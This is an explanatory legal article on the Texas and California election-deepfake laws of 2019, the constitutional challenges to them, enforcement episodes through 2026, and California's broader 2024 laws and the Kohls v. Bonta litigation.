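# The 2019 Texas and California election-deepfake laws and Public Citizen's campaign for state legislation

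## Background: fake videos of candidates and the constitutional protection of campaign speech

In 2019 Texas and California each passed a law against deceptive fake recordings of political candidates in the weeks before an election. The laws respond to deepfakes, which are realistic fake video, audio or images of a real person, now usually made with artificial intelligence (AI). Texas Senate Bill 751 (SB 751) made it a crime to create a deceptive video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California Assembly Bill 730 (AB 730) allowed candidates to sue over manipulated recordings of themselves distributed within 60 days of an election, unless the recordings carried a notice of the manipulation. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) names Texas, California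 and Virginia as the first states to enact any law on deepfakes, and counts 319 state bills on the subject between 2019 and 2024. During that period the advocacy group Public Citizen listed the Texas and California laws in a tracker of state bills. It also offered legislators a model law to adapt, with wording that matches parts of the two statutes.

Whether such laws are constitutional depends largely on the First Amendment, which gives political speech its strongest protection and extends some of that protection to falsehoods.

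### The fear of a late fake

In 2019, legislators worried that a convincing fake video could appear too close to an election for anyone to rebut it. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), by two law professors, called an election a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they cannot take back. An attacker can release a fake early enough for it to circulate but too late for the victim to expose it. The paper's example was the French presidential election of 2017, when Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some and released them in bulk. The operation had little effect, partly because Macron's team and the press had time to find the flaws. They would have had almost no time if a fake video of Macron had appeared as the polls opened.

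Chesney and Citron also described a "liar's dividend," in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake once the public knows that recordings can be forged. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, the Democrat who wrote AB 730, included the phrase in its press release on the bill's signing, *New Election Integrity Measure Signed into Law in Anticipation of 2020 Election* (2019). The Texas bill's sponsor conceded, in a statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), that a total ban on the technology would probably be unconstitutional, and proposed a narrow limit around elections, where the threat might be greatest.

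The best-known fake of that year involved no AI. On May 22, 2019, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at an event held by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a clip in which she sounded drunk. According to *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* (Harwell, 2019), someone had slowed the footage to about 75 percent of its original speed and apparently adjusted the pitch so that her voice would still sound natural. By the morning of May 24, one version had 2.3 million views. Fact-checkers exposed the edit within days, but Nichols (2019) reported in *After doctored Pelosi video, expert warns of unchecked ‘misinformation campaigns’* that millions of people had already watched it. YouTube removed copies, while Facebook left the clip up and attached warnings.

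Berman cited the Pelosi clip repeatedly, and it influenced the scope of the California bill. The Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019), a staff analysis, notes that the bill covered any intentional manipulation that a reasonable observer would take for authentic, regardless of the software used. But the clip is weaker evidence for the threat of a fake released just before an election, because it appeared more than nine months before Pelosi next faced voters. A ban limited to the last 30 or 60 days would not have covered it.

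The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 972* (2022), an analysis of a later bill to extend the California law, lists Berman's other examples. None of these was a convincing forgery of a candidate on the eve of a vote either. In Gabon, soldiers attempted a coup after rumours that a video of the country's long-absent president was a deepfake, so the damage came from suspicion. In Belgium, a socialist party commissioned a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgians to leave international climate accords. The fake Trump admitted at the end that the video was fake, but the Flemish subtitles omitted the admission. The 2019 legislatures were acting on a forecast of such forgeries, and Berman explained the haste to a Senate committee: "Shame on us if we wait until 2021 to deal with this," according to CBS News' *California Lawmaker Proposes Ban On 'Deep Fake' Videos*, an Associated Press report.

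### What candidates could already do

Before 2019, a candidate targeted by a fake had some legal remedies. Defamation law allows a person to sue over a false statement that damages their reputation. A related claim, false light, covers publicity that gives a misleading and offensive picture of someone. Fraud law punishes deliberate deception that causes harm, usually the loss of money or property. California also had a 1998 statute that required a disclaimer when a campaign superimposed a candidate's image on another picture, or another person's image on a picture of the candidate, but it did not cover audio or video.

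Newspaper publishers and cable companies argued that existing law was enough because candidates could already bring defamation and false light claims over deepfakes, Courthouse News Service reported in *California Senate Approves Anti-Deepfake Bill Despite Free Speech Concerns* (2019).

The design of AB 730 suggests that its sponsor thought these remedies too slow. A plaintiff who wins a defamation suit normally receives damages, but damages paid after an election do nothing for a candidate who lost it. AB 730 therefore let a candidate ask a court for an order to stop distribution and gave such cases priority over other civil matters. The publishers replied that priority did not guarantee a ruling before election day. The California Judges Association took no position, but its counsel hinted that judges were uneasy about fitting these suits into their calendars around election dates, according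 to Courthouse News Service's *Bill to Fight ‘Deepfake’ Videos Advances in California, Despite Free-Speech Fears* (2019).

### The free-speech rules

American courts first ask whether a law restricting speech is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based because it does not cover fake videos of other people, such as film stars. If the ban covered only videos that hurt candidates and not those that flattered them, a challenger could also call it viewpoint-based, meaning that it favours one side. Courts are especially hostile to viewpoint-based laws, but the Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that singling out a subject is enough to trigger the most demanding review, even if the law treats all opinions on that subject alike.

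That review is strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling state interest by narrowly tailored means. The Eighth Circuit's *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a decision of the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, breaks narrow tailoring into four parts:

- the law actually advances the interest
- it does not restrict more speech than the interest requires
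- it does not leave comparable sources of the same harm untouched
- no alternative would work as well while restricting less speech

Few speech restrictions survive strict scrutiny. Courts readily accept that honest elections are a compelling interest, but they tend to find that election laws restricting speech are not narrowly tailored to that interest.

Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is; it does not require spite. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove actual malice to win damages for defamation over their official conduct, and AB 730 borrowed this standard.

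In a facial challenge, the claimant argues that a law is invalid as written, and a win can end its enforcement altogether. In an as-applied challenge, the claimant contests only the law's use against a particular speaker, and a win leaves the law otherwise in force. Speakers who face a credible threat of enforcement can often sue before they are punished, so a statute that prosecutors rarely use can still be challenged in court.

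The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made such claims a crime. The Supreme Court struck the act down. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and two applied a milder test, but all six agreed that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. The government can punish defamation, fraud and perjury because each is tied to a further harm, such as damage to a reputation, a victim's financial loss or an unfair trial. The four justices feared that a general power to punish falsehood would let officials draw up a list of subjects on which lying was illegal.

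Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote for the two, said that a political lie is more likely than most lies to change what people do, because it may win votes. But he added that prosecuting a political lie is also more dangerous than prosecuting other lies, because the prosecution may change the election's result. Both sides of the deepfake debate can use his remarks.

### Two state bans on campaign lies

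Several states had banned campaign falsehoods long before deepfakes existed. Two federal appeals courts struck down such bans in the years after *Alvarez*, and both laws required actual malice.

Minnesota made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread falsehoods about a ballot question in paid political advertising or campaign material. Almost anyone could start a case by filing a complaint with a state office. Advocacy groups that opposed school-funding measures sued, saying that the law deterred them from speaking. In *281 Care Committee*, the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated political speech, and Minnesota lost on nearly every part of the test. The state's lawyers had appealed to common sense and offered no proof that lies about ballot questions were a serious problem. The court also concluded that the law tended to "perpetuate the very fraud it is allegedly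 designed to prohibit", since a campaigner could file a complaint just to damage an opponent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arneson v. 281 Care Committee*, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

Ohio's law is the closer precedent because it covered false statements about candidates. In 2010 Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel found probable cause to believe that the group had broken the law. The group sued. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), the Sixth Circuit accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it, for five reasons. A preliminary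 finding could do serious political damage, yet the process did not guarantee a final decision before the vote. Nobody screened out frivolous complaints. The law covered trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size, and it applied to businesses that only carried other people's messages. It was also too broad in some respects and too narrow in others to serve its purpose.

Careful drafting can fix some of these faults. AB 730 excluded trivial falsehoods by requiring that the altered recording leave a fundamentally different impression from the original, and it let only the candidate shown in the recording sue. The timing problem is harder to fix. California's publishers quoted the *Driehaus* ruling on timing when they opposed AB 730, and the objection is a reasonable one against any law meant to protect a vote that may take place before the judge rules.

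### The case for treating forged recordings differently

Supporters of the 2019 laws answer that a forged recording differs from a spoken lie. When a campaign says its opponent took a bribe, voters know the accusation comes from a rival, but a fake video of the opponent taking the money looks like proof. The Senate Judiciary Committee called recordings "powerful evidence of what truly took place", and Citron told the Associated Press that people tend to believe video and audio "as a visceral matter", particularly when the content is salacious or fits what they already believe. On this view, forging a recording is counterfeiting evidence, and is closer to fraud or perjury than to ordinary campaign exaggeration.

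Berman's own argument, which was about likeness, was that no court had found a First Amendment right "to literally put their words into my mouth". *Alvarez* gives this some support, since the plurality listed invasion of privacy among the harms that can justify punishing a false statement. But the argument fits AB 730 poorly, because the law allowed fakes that carried the required notice, even though they still used the candidate's face and voice without permission. The argument also doesn't fit the Pelosi clip, in which every word was Pelosi's own. The California law addressed the deception of voters, and the evidence argument supports it better.

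Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to legislators in support of an earlier version of AB 730. He argued that deepfakes add nothing to public debate and that the bill used the same actual malice standard that governs defamation of public figures. The publishers pointed out that defamation requires injury to reputation, whereas AB 730 required only an intent to injure or deceive. Loewenstein (2024) similarly concluded that a proposed federal ban on deepfakes of candidates in political advertisements would be constitutional, because less restrictive measures fail to address the danger.

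A federal judge in Hawaii heard evidence on this question and reached the opposite conclusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on a law blog, reproduces much of the January 2026 ruling. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are highly realistic, memorable and spread too fast for correction. The challengers' expert replied that written misinformation is also convincing, memorable and quick to spread. Judge Shanlyn Park found that counter-speech and voter education were workable alternatives and that Hawaii had not shown its existing laws to be inadequate. The state had conceded that much of what it restricted was already unprotected defamation. This points to a trade-off for legislatures, because a deepfake law that stays closer to defamation is safer in court but adds less to existing law. The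 ruling comes from a single trial court and concerns a broader statute than either 2019 law, one that applied from February to the general election. Still, it shows that a judge can hear this evidence in full and apply *Alvarez* to deepfakes without an exception.

### From 2019 to 2026

- June 2019: the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) becomes law. It takes effect on September 1.
- October 3, 2019: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signs AB 730, with a sunset, or expiry date, of January 1, 2023.
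- June 2022: a California Senate committee considers AB 972, a bill to extend the law to 2027. Its staff know of no case brought under AB 730 and no suit against it.
- 2023 and 2024: Public Citizen publishes its tracker and model law.
- September 17, 2024: Newsom signs two further laws, AB 2839 on deceptive election communications and AB 2655 on the duties of online platforms. On October 2 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocks most of AB 2839.
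- August 2025: Mendez permanently blocks AB 2839 under the First Amendment. Mendez also bars California from enforcing AB 2655 against the platforms X and Rumble, on the ground that it conflicts with federal internet law. California appeals in September.
- January 2026: Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counts 28 states with laws on political deepfakes. At the end of the month the Hawaii law falls.

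Public Citizen, which pressed for many of these state laws, is a non-profit consumer-advocacy organisation that Ralph Nader founded in 1971.

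## Texas SB 751: a crime limited to video in the last 30 days

SB 751 added subsections (d) and (e) to section 255.004 of the Texas Election Code, which already made it a crime to give a false source for a campaign message. The bill passed the Senate 31–0 in April 2019 and the House 141–3 in May, according to the Texas Legislature's final text.

### The elements of the offence

To convict, a prosecutor must show that the defendant intended to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Almost everyone who makes a political video intends to influence the result. Because either intent is enough, the law covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones and does not favour one side.

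The defendant must also have created a "deep fake video" and caused its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election. Because the statute requires both acts, someone who only reposts another person's fake commits no offence, nor does a platform that hosts it. Jared Schroeder, a journalism professor, missed this point when he objected in a September 2019 TribTalk opinion article, *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts*, that the law would make Facebook and YouTube liable. The requirement does complicate cases against campaigns, because if a consultant makes the video and a candidate posts it, the prosecutor has to tie both acts to the same defendant.

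The law defines a deep fake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that seems to show "a real person performing an action that did not occur in reality". The state must prove this intent as well as the intent to influence the election. The person shown need not be a candidate. The definition depends on whether the event happened, not on whether the message is true, so a fake video of a candidate reading their own genuine tweets could qualify. The definition fits the slowed Pelosi clip less well, because Pelosi really gave that speech. A prosecutor would have to argue that slurring the words was a separate action that never occurred.

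The Senate's engrossed text covered only a video "created with artificial intelligence". The House elections committee removed those words, and the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, C.S.S.B. 751* lists the deletion as the committee's only substantial change. The final law therefore covers videos made with ordinary editing, and perhaps even those made with a lookalike actor. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's analysis of the final bill still describes a ban on videos made with artificial intelligence, because it repeats the statement from the original bill.

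A violation is a Class A misdemeanor, which carries up to a year in jail, according to Dale's CNN report *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*.

The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Election Code Section 251.006* also places a large limit on SB 751 by exempting candidates for federal office from the title that contains it. The exemption mentions only candidates, so a prosecutor might argue that the law still covers outside groups' ads in federal races. But The Dallas Express treats federal races as outside the law, as does a Houston Chronicle newsletter that Eraldo (2026) reposted in *Thank You for Your Donation*. Other coverage, such as KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026), mentions only the 30-day limit.

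The law also leaves out several things that a candidate or a satirist might look for:

- **Audio:** a cloned voice in a radio ad or a phone call is not a video.
- **Still images:** a forged photograph on a leaflet is outside the law, however convincing it is.
- **A label exemption:** unlike in California, a label is only evidence that the maker did not intend to deceive.
- **A satire exemption:** a satirist also has to rely on the absence of any intent to deceive, and may have to prove the point in a criminal court.
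- **A civil remedy:** the law gives a candidate no right to sue or to ask a judge to have the video taken down. The candidate has to persuade the police or a prosecutor to act.

### The law in practice

Houston mayor Sylvester Turner invoked the law in October 2019, a few weeks after it took effect. He wanted the district attorney to investigate Tony Buzbee, a rival in the mayoral election, over an ad about a city intern with a $95,000 salary. The ad showed a text message between the intern and Turner on a phone, and it used a photo of Turner that his campaign said someone had altered to widen his nose. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee’s attack ad*, Buzbee conceded that the message was an artistic rendering but said phone records showed that Turner and the intern had texted late at night.

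Turner's case was weak because neither a mock-up of a text message nor a widened nose shows a person doing something. Even the former prosecutor whose firm reviewed the ad for Turner's campaign knew of no law that Buzbee had broken, according to KPRC 2's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee*.

The 2024 mailer against Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, was much closer to what legislators had feared in 2019. Club for Growth Action, a political action committee, paid for a forged picture of Phelan hugging Nancy Pelosi. The reverse side put him at a lectern at a House Democratic news conference. The Texas Tribune reported that the law did not cover the mailer, both because it used photographs rather than video and because it went out just before the 30-day period began. Andrew Cates, a political lawyer, told a House committee that legislators should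 extend the law to audio and text and make the offense a felony, because some groups fear felonies and have never heard of the misdemeanor. The committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione, doubted that the law should distinguish pictures from video, since a video is itself a series of images played quickly.

In 2026 James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, became the main target of AI ads in Texas. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an 85-second video in which a lifelike Talarico read out old tweets. The tweets were real, but there is no evidence Talarico ever made the admiring remarks about them that the video added. In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI ads, including one of Talarico in a dress singing about transgender children. The six ads appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times, according to Tuquero (2026).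 In September Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, released a video of Talarico reading invented Bible passages, the San Antonio Current reported.

All of these ads came out well before the last 30 days, and all concerned a federal race, so a longer window alone would not have brought them under the law. The gap is serious because advertisers had spent $500 million on that one race by late October, according to *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026).

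The March ad also shows how hard it can be to prove intent to deceive. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared for almost the whole video, but in small, mostly faint type in a corner. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that he missed the label the first time he watched the ad. A defence lawyer would cite the label as proof of honesty, and a prosecutor would respond by pointing to its size.

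Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, made the most serious attempt to start a prosecution. She was running for a state office, so the federal exemption did not apply. The Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, had posted two AI-generated videos of her on X. On September 19, 2026, she filed a complaint and an affidavit with the Travis County Sheriff's Office, according to *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* (Leggio, 2026).

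Goodwin complained 45 days before the November 3 election, but the 30-day period before the election did not begin until October 4. One AI video, which shows Goodwin as the spoilsport at a University of Texas football game, was already out by September 14, when *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad* (Priest, 2026) examined its use of university trademarks. Goodwin instead counted back from the start of early in-person voting on October 19. That moves the start of the 30 days to September 19, and the videos stayed up until September 20. For this argument to work, a court would have to treat the start of early voting as the "election" and leaving an old post online as publishing or distributing it again.

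Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, made the timing argument and also called the videos "an obvious parody produced to entertain". SB 751 has no satire exemption, so the parody defence depends on whether the maker intended to deceive. A maker who expects everyone to get the joke does not have that intent, even if some viewers are fooled. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that many people mistake parody for real content because they are scrolling quickly, and that the makers are often happy about it. A prosecutor would need evidence that the particular campaign was happy for viewers to be fooled.

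Patrick's campaign deleted the videos on September 20. Goodwin's spokeswoman called this an apparent admission of guilt, but no charge has become public.

No other prosecution or conviction under subsection (d) has come to light since 2019. The law may deter campaigns from releasing fakes in the final month, or the offence may be so narrow that campaigns rarely do anything it might cover. The known episodes fit the second explanation better. A campaign can comply by releasing its fake before the final 30 days. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher, told Tuquero that much of the damage will already have been done by the time the Texas ban begins.

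### Ex parte Stafford

The most important ruling for SB 751 concerns a related offence. John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist and former Plano City Council candidate, sent voters text messages that identified the Republicans in local nonpartisan races. Prosecutors alleged that the messages looked as if they came from a Republican or conservative campaign, and charged him under subsection 255.004(b), the "true source" law. This law made it a crime to knowingly represent that a campaign communication came from "a source other than its true source". Like SB 751, it required intent to injure a candidate or influence an election.

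Stafford challenged the law on its face before trial. The trial judge rejected the challenge, but an appeals court in Dallas accepted it in 2023. According to the State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex parte* (2023), the court thought the law could even reach a campaign volunteer who sent texts from an anonymised number.

The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, agreed in September 2024 that subsection (b) was invalid. Judge McClure (2024), in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford*, wrote for the majority. The court applied strict scrutiny and accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in preventing dishonest conduct that harms elections. But it held that the law was not narrowly tailored, for several reasons:

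- Influencing elections is "the essence of political speech", so the intent requirement excluded almost nothing. Even a reminder to vote on Saturday would meet it.
- The law could reach messages that were accurate and misled nobody.
- It had no requirement of materiality, meaning that the falsehood did not have to matter.
- It had no exception for people who reposted a message on social media.
- Another section of the code already banned people from misrepresenting their own identity in campaign messages.

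The majority added that citizens should not have to depend on a prosecutor's sense of humour when they discuss politics.

Keller's concurring opinion in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), which three other judges joined, concentrated on parody and pen names. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", the name of a Roman statesman, while trying to influence the votes on ratifying the US Constitution. The Texas law, read literally, would have made that a crime. It could also have covered a satirist who attributed invented remarks to a candidate. Keller suggested that the legislature might have avoided the problem by limiting the offence to someone who "asserts as fact" that a message has a false source, but thought it was too late for a court to read those words into the law.

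Judge Yeary, the only dissenter in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), accused the majority of reading the law broadly in order to strike it down. In Yeary's view, the law banned only falsely attributing a message to a real person or organisation, which is a kind of fraud and may have no constitutional protection. On that reading, parodists and people who innocently reposted the message would not be guilty, because they had no intent to defraud.

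### Whether the reasoning reaches deepfakes

The *Stafford* court did not rule on subsection (d), and no other court is known to have done so. Its reasoning could extend to subsection (d), which has the same intent clause that the majority found too broad to limit anything and also lacks a materiality requirement. A candidate for state office who, in the last 30 days before an election, ran an ad ending with AI footage of a rally that never took place, hoping viewers would believe it, would meet every element of the offence, even if few voters cared. Both subsections also expose political speakers to jail. Schroeder predicted in 2019 that the courts would strike down SB 751, mainly because *Alvarez* protects even deliberate lies, and *Stafford* adds a Texas precedent to that argument.

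The argument against is that subsection (d) avoids the main fault in subsection (b). The majority's chief complaint was that the true source law punished people who had deceived nobody. SB 751 applies only if a video shows something that did not happen and its maker intended to deceive. The intent requirement serves much the same purpose as Keller's "assert as fact", and it protects honest parody. The offence does not cover people who only repost. The majority also said that counter-speech might not have been a workable alternative to the true source law, after the state had argued that corrections often come too late in a campaign. Texas is well placed to make the same argument for a ban confined to the last 30 days.

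SB 751's narrow drafting helps it in one part of strict scrutiny but hurts it in another, because the law bans a fake video while permitting a fake audio recording or photograph of the same event. It also permits publishing the video 31 days before the election.

Subsection (d) is easier to defend than subsection (b), and a court could uphold it without contradicting *Stafford*. The lack of a materiality requirement is the subsection's weakest point, because a judge cannot easily read one into the text. Texas would also need evidence that defamation and fraud law are inadequate, which Hawaii failed to provide in its own case.

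### The failed bills of 2025

Texas legislators filed several bills for the 2025 session that would have widened the offence. *H.B. No. 401*, by Representative González of El Paso, would have deleted the 30-day limit, so that the ban applied all year. González's *H.B. No. 556* would have kept the limit but extended the ban beyond video to images, audio and text. Bills filed in the Senate included SB 893 and SB 228. *S.B. No. 228*, by Senator West, one of the two senators named on the 2019 bill, would have created a separate offence covering AI-manipulated images, audio and video of candidates and officeholders in political advertising.

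Another proposal in the Texas Legislature's records would have extended the law to altered images, with exemptions for labelled images and for images that a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire. But it would also have removed the words "created with the intent to deceive" from the definition of a deep fake video. Unless another part of the offence still required that intent, the change would have removed Texas's strongest response to *Stafford*.

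The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, criticized HB 556 and SB 228 as legislators began filing bills for the session. FIRE's *Texas legislators file unconstitutional bills to prohibit use of AI* argued that both bills were unconstitutional under *Stafford*, and that Texas law already covers forgery, fraud and defamation. FIRE also warned that candidates could face prosecution for altering their own voices. Its example was Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress who used an AI version of her voice after a brain disease weakened her natural one.

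The Wexton example is not very persuasive, since HB 556 required an intent to deceive, and a speaker who is open about using a synthetic voice does not intend to deceive anyone. FIRE's comparison with California is stronger. SB 228's test was whether a fake would give a reasonable person "a fundamentally different understanding or impression", which is close to the wording of a California law that a federal judge had already blocked.

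HB 366, which Phelan wrote for the same session, would instead have required disclosure. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. No. 366*, the committee version, applied the requirement only to officeholders, candidates and political committees that spent more than $100 on political advertising. The Texas Ethics Commission would have set the size, font and colour of the notice, and a violation would have been a Class A misdemeanor, according to The Texas Tribune's *With AI on the rise, Texas House passes bill requiring more transparency* (2025). Hardline conservatives objected that the state could jail people over political memes. The $100 threshold and the limits on who was covered partly answered this objection, because an ordinary person sharing a joke would not have needed to include the notice, although a campaign would have.

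The House passed HB 366 in the spring of 2025, and the Senate passed its own version, but neither bill passed both chambers. HB 366 never reached a Senate committee, according to the Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn*. Dan Patrick presided over the Senate, and his campaign would probably have had to label the Goodwin videos if HB 366 had become law.

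## California AB 730: a civil ban with a label exemption

AB 730 added a civil ban on election deepfakes to section 20010 of the California Elections Code but did not make them a crime. Candidates enforce the ban by suing, and a distributor can avoid it by labelling the deepfake.

### What the law forbids

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) applies to any "person, committee, or other entity" that distributes a deceptive image or recording of a candidate. A person who reposts someone else's fake can therefore be liable in California, whereas Texas punishes only people who both create a fake and have it published.

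The ban applies only to distribution within 60 days of an election in which a candidate is on the ballot. The distributor must act with actual malice, so anyone who believes the recording is genuine is not liable. The distributor must also intend either to damage the candidate's reputation or to trick someone into voting "for or against" the candidate. The ban therefore also covers flattering fakes meant to win votes, such as a video of a candidate receiving a medal they never won.

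The media must also be "materially deceptive," meaning that a reasonable person would take it for authentic and would get a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from it than from the unaltered original. The slowed Pelosi clip fits this definition well because it made a sober speaker seem drunk. The need for a fundamentally different impression is also a materiality requirement, which the Texas court in *Ex parte Stafford* found missing from the true source law.

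The comparison with an original is awkward for many current deepfakes, because a video of a candidate generated from a text prompt has no unaltered version. A court would probably still apply the law, since deepfakes were the immediate reason for the bill, but a defendant could argue that it doesn't cover such videos.

A distributor can avoid the ban by adding the label "This video has been manipulated," with "image" or "audio" in place of "video" where appropriate. On screen, the label must be easy to read, at least as large as the largest other text, and visible for the whole of a video. In an audio clip, it must be spoken clearly at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in clips longer than two minutes. The faint "AI GENERATED" label on the Talarico video in Texas would almost certainly have failed both the wording and legibility requirements.

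Satire and parody need no label, although the law defines neither. Broadcasters can show a fake in news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in question. Newspapers, magazines and news websites can publish one if they state clearly that it misrepresents the candidate. A station that is paid to air a fake is exempt outright, so any lawsuit would have to be against the advertiser. The law also preserves online services' rights under Section 230, the federal statute that bars courts from treating them as the publisher of what their users post.

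Only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears can sue. The candidate can seek a court order to stop the distribution, and damages for both measurable losses and less measurable harms, such as a damaged reputation. The candidate must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The court may award legal fees to the winning side, so a candidate who sues over a genuine recording risks paying the defendant's fees.

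### The older photograph rule and the bill's passage

Section 20010 already contained a 1998 rule on superimposed photographs, which AB 730 suspended until AB 730 itself expired. The Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting traced that rule to a 1997 brochure from Illinois, in which a candidate for the state legislature put his face over another man's to suggest he had attended a bill signing. The photograph rule is broader than AB 730 in some respects, because it applies all year and lets any registered voter ask for an injunction. But it covers only pictures, and it limits a candidate's damages to what the offending material cost to produce and distribute.

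AB 730 began as a bill to keep the records of pre-registered voters confidential. After the Assembly approved it, the Senate replaced the text with the deepfake provisions. Three days after its last amendment, the bill went back to the Assembly's elections committee, which Berman chaired. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation supported the bill, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had opposed an earlier version.

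The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California and a cable-industry association also opposed an earlier version in a joint letter, and their objections still apply to the final law. They argued that labels would teach voters to trust anything unlabelled, although the law covers only a fraction of misleading media. They also predicted that candidates would sue to cast doubt on genuine recordings, since no court would settle the matter before election day. The fee rule and the high standard of proof discourage such suits, but a candidate who only wants publicity might accept the risk.

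Their other objection was that federal law prevents the bill from working on social media and in many television ads, where voters are most likely to see deepfakes. This is partly right. Section 230 shields the platforms, and it also protects users, so a person who reposts someone else's fake might claim immunity too. But it does not protect people who post their own fakes, so a campaign that uploads one is still liable.

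### Two extensions and no known lawsuits

*Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022) moved AB 730's expiry date from January 1, 2023, to January 1, 2027. *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), which became law on September 19, 2026, moved it to January 1, 2031, without changing the ban's wording. AB 686 passed the Assembly 63–14 and the Senate 30–6, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026). If legislators let the ban lapse in 2031, the 1998 photograph rule will return.

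Lawmakers have renewed the law twice, with no known court case involving it. Committee staff knew of none in 2022, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 686 (Berman)* (2026) mentions none, although it discusses the litigation over a later California law. Berman told the committee that the law dissuades people from making and spreading fakes. That may be true, but candidates may also have decided not to sue because they thought a suit would be too slow to help them. The lack of challenges to the law itself is easier to explain, because satirists have led the challenges to California's later laws, and AB 730 exempts satire without requiring a label.

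### The 2024 laws

In 2024 the legislature passed two much broader laws. AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, added a second ban, in section 20012 of the Elections Code. It differed from AB 730 on almost every point:

| | AB 730 (2019) | AB 2839 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 60 days before an election | 120 days before, and up to 60 days after for some content |
| Subjects | Candidates | Candidates, elected officials, elections officials, voting machines, ballots and voting sites |
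| Harm | Intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter | Content reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in a result |
| Who can sue | The candidate shown | Anyone who received the content, as well as candidates, committees and elections officials |
| Effect of a label | Lifts the ban for everyone | Lifts the ban only for satire and for candidates' fakes of themselves |
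| Satire | Exempt | Exempt only with a label |

One of AB 2839's most important changes was to narrow the label exemption. AB 730 had let a campaign run any fake if it added the notice, but under AB 2839 a label no longer exempted a campaign's fake of its opponent unless the fake was satire.

AB 2655 regulated platforms with at least a million Californian users. It required them to let residents report deceptive election content, to answer each report within 36 hours, and to remove or label qualifying content within 72 hours. The removal duty applied in the 120 days before an election, and the labeling duty began six months before. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties. As introduced, the bill included a clause preserving Section 230 rights, as AB 730 does, but legislators deleted it within weeks, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering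 Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), a filing by lawyers for several of the law's challengers.

### *Kohls v. Bonta*

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then vice president and a presidential candidate. In the video, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a deep-state puppet. Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, the owner of X, quickly reposted the video, and it passed 100 million views. Newsom wrote that it "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

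AB 730 could not have stopped the video, which appeared 102 days before the election and was arguably satire. Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on September 17, and Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Judge Mendez's October 2 injunction blocked most of AB 2839 for the rest of the campaign because he found that the law was probably too broad and probably compelled speech. California did not appeal that order. X, Rumble, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share such material, also brought challenges.

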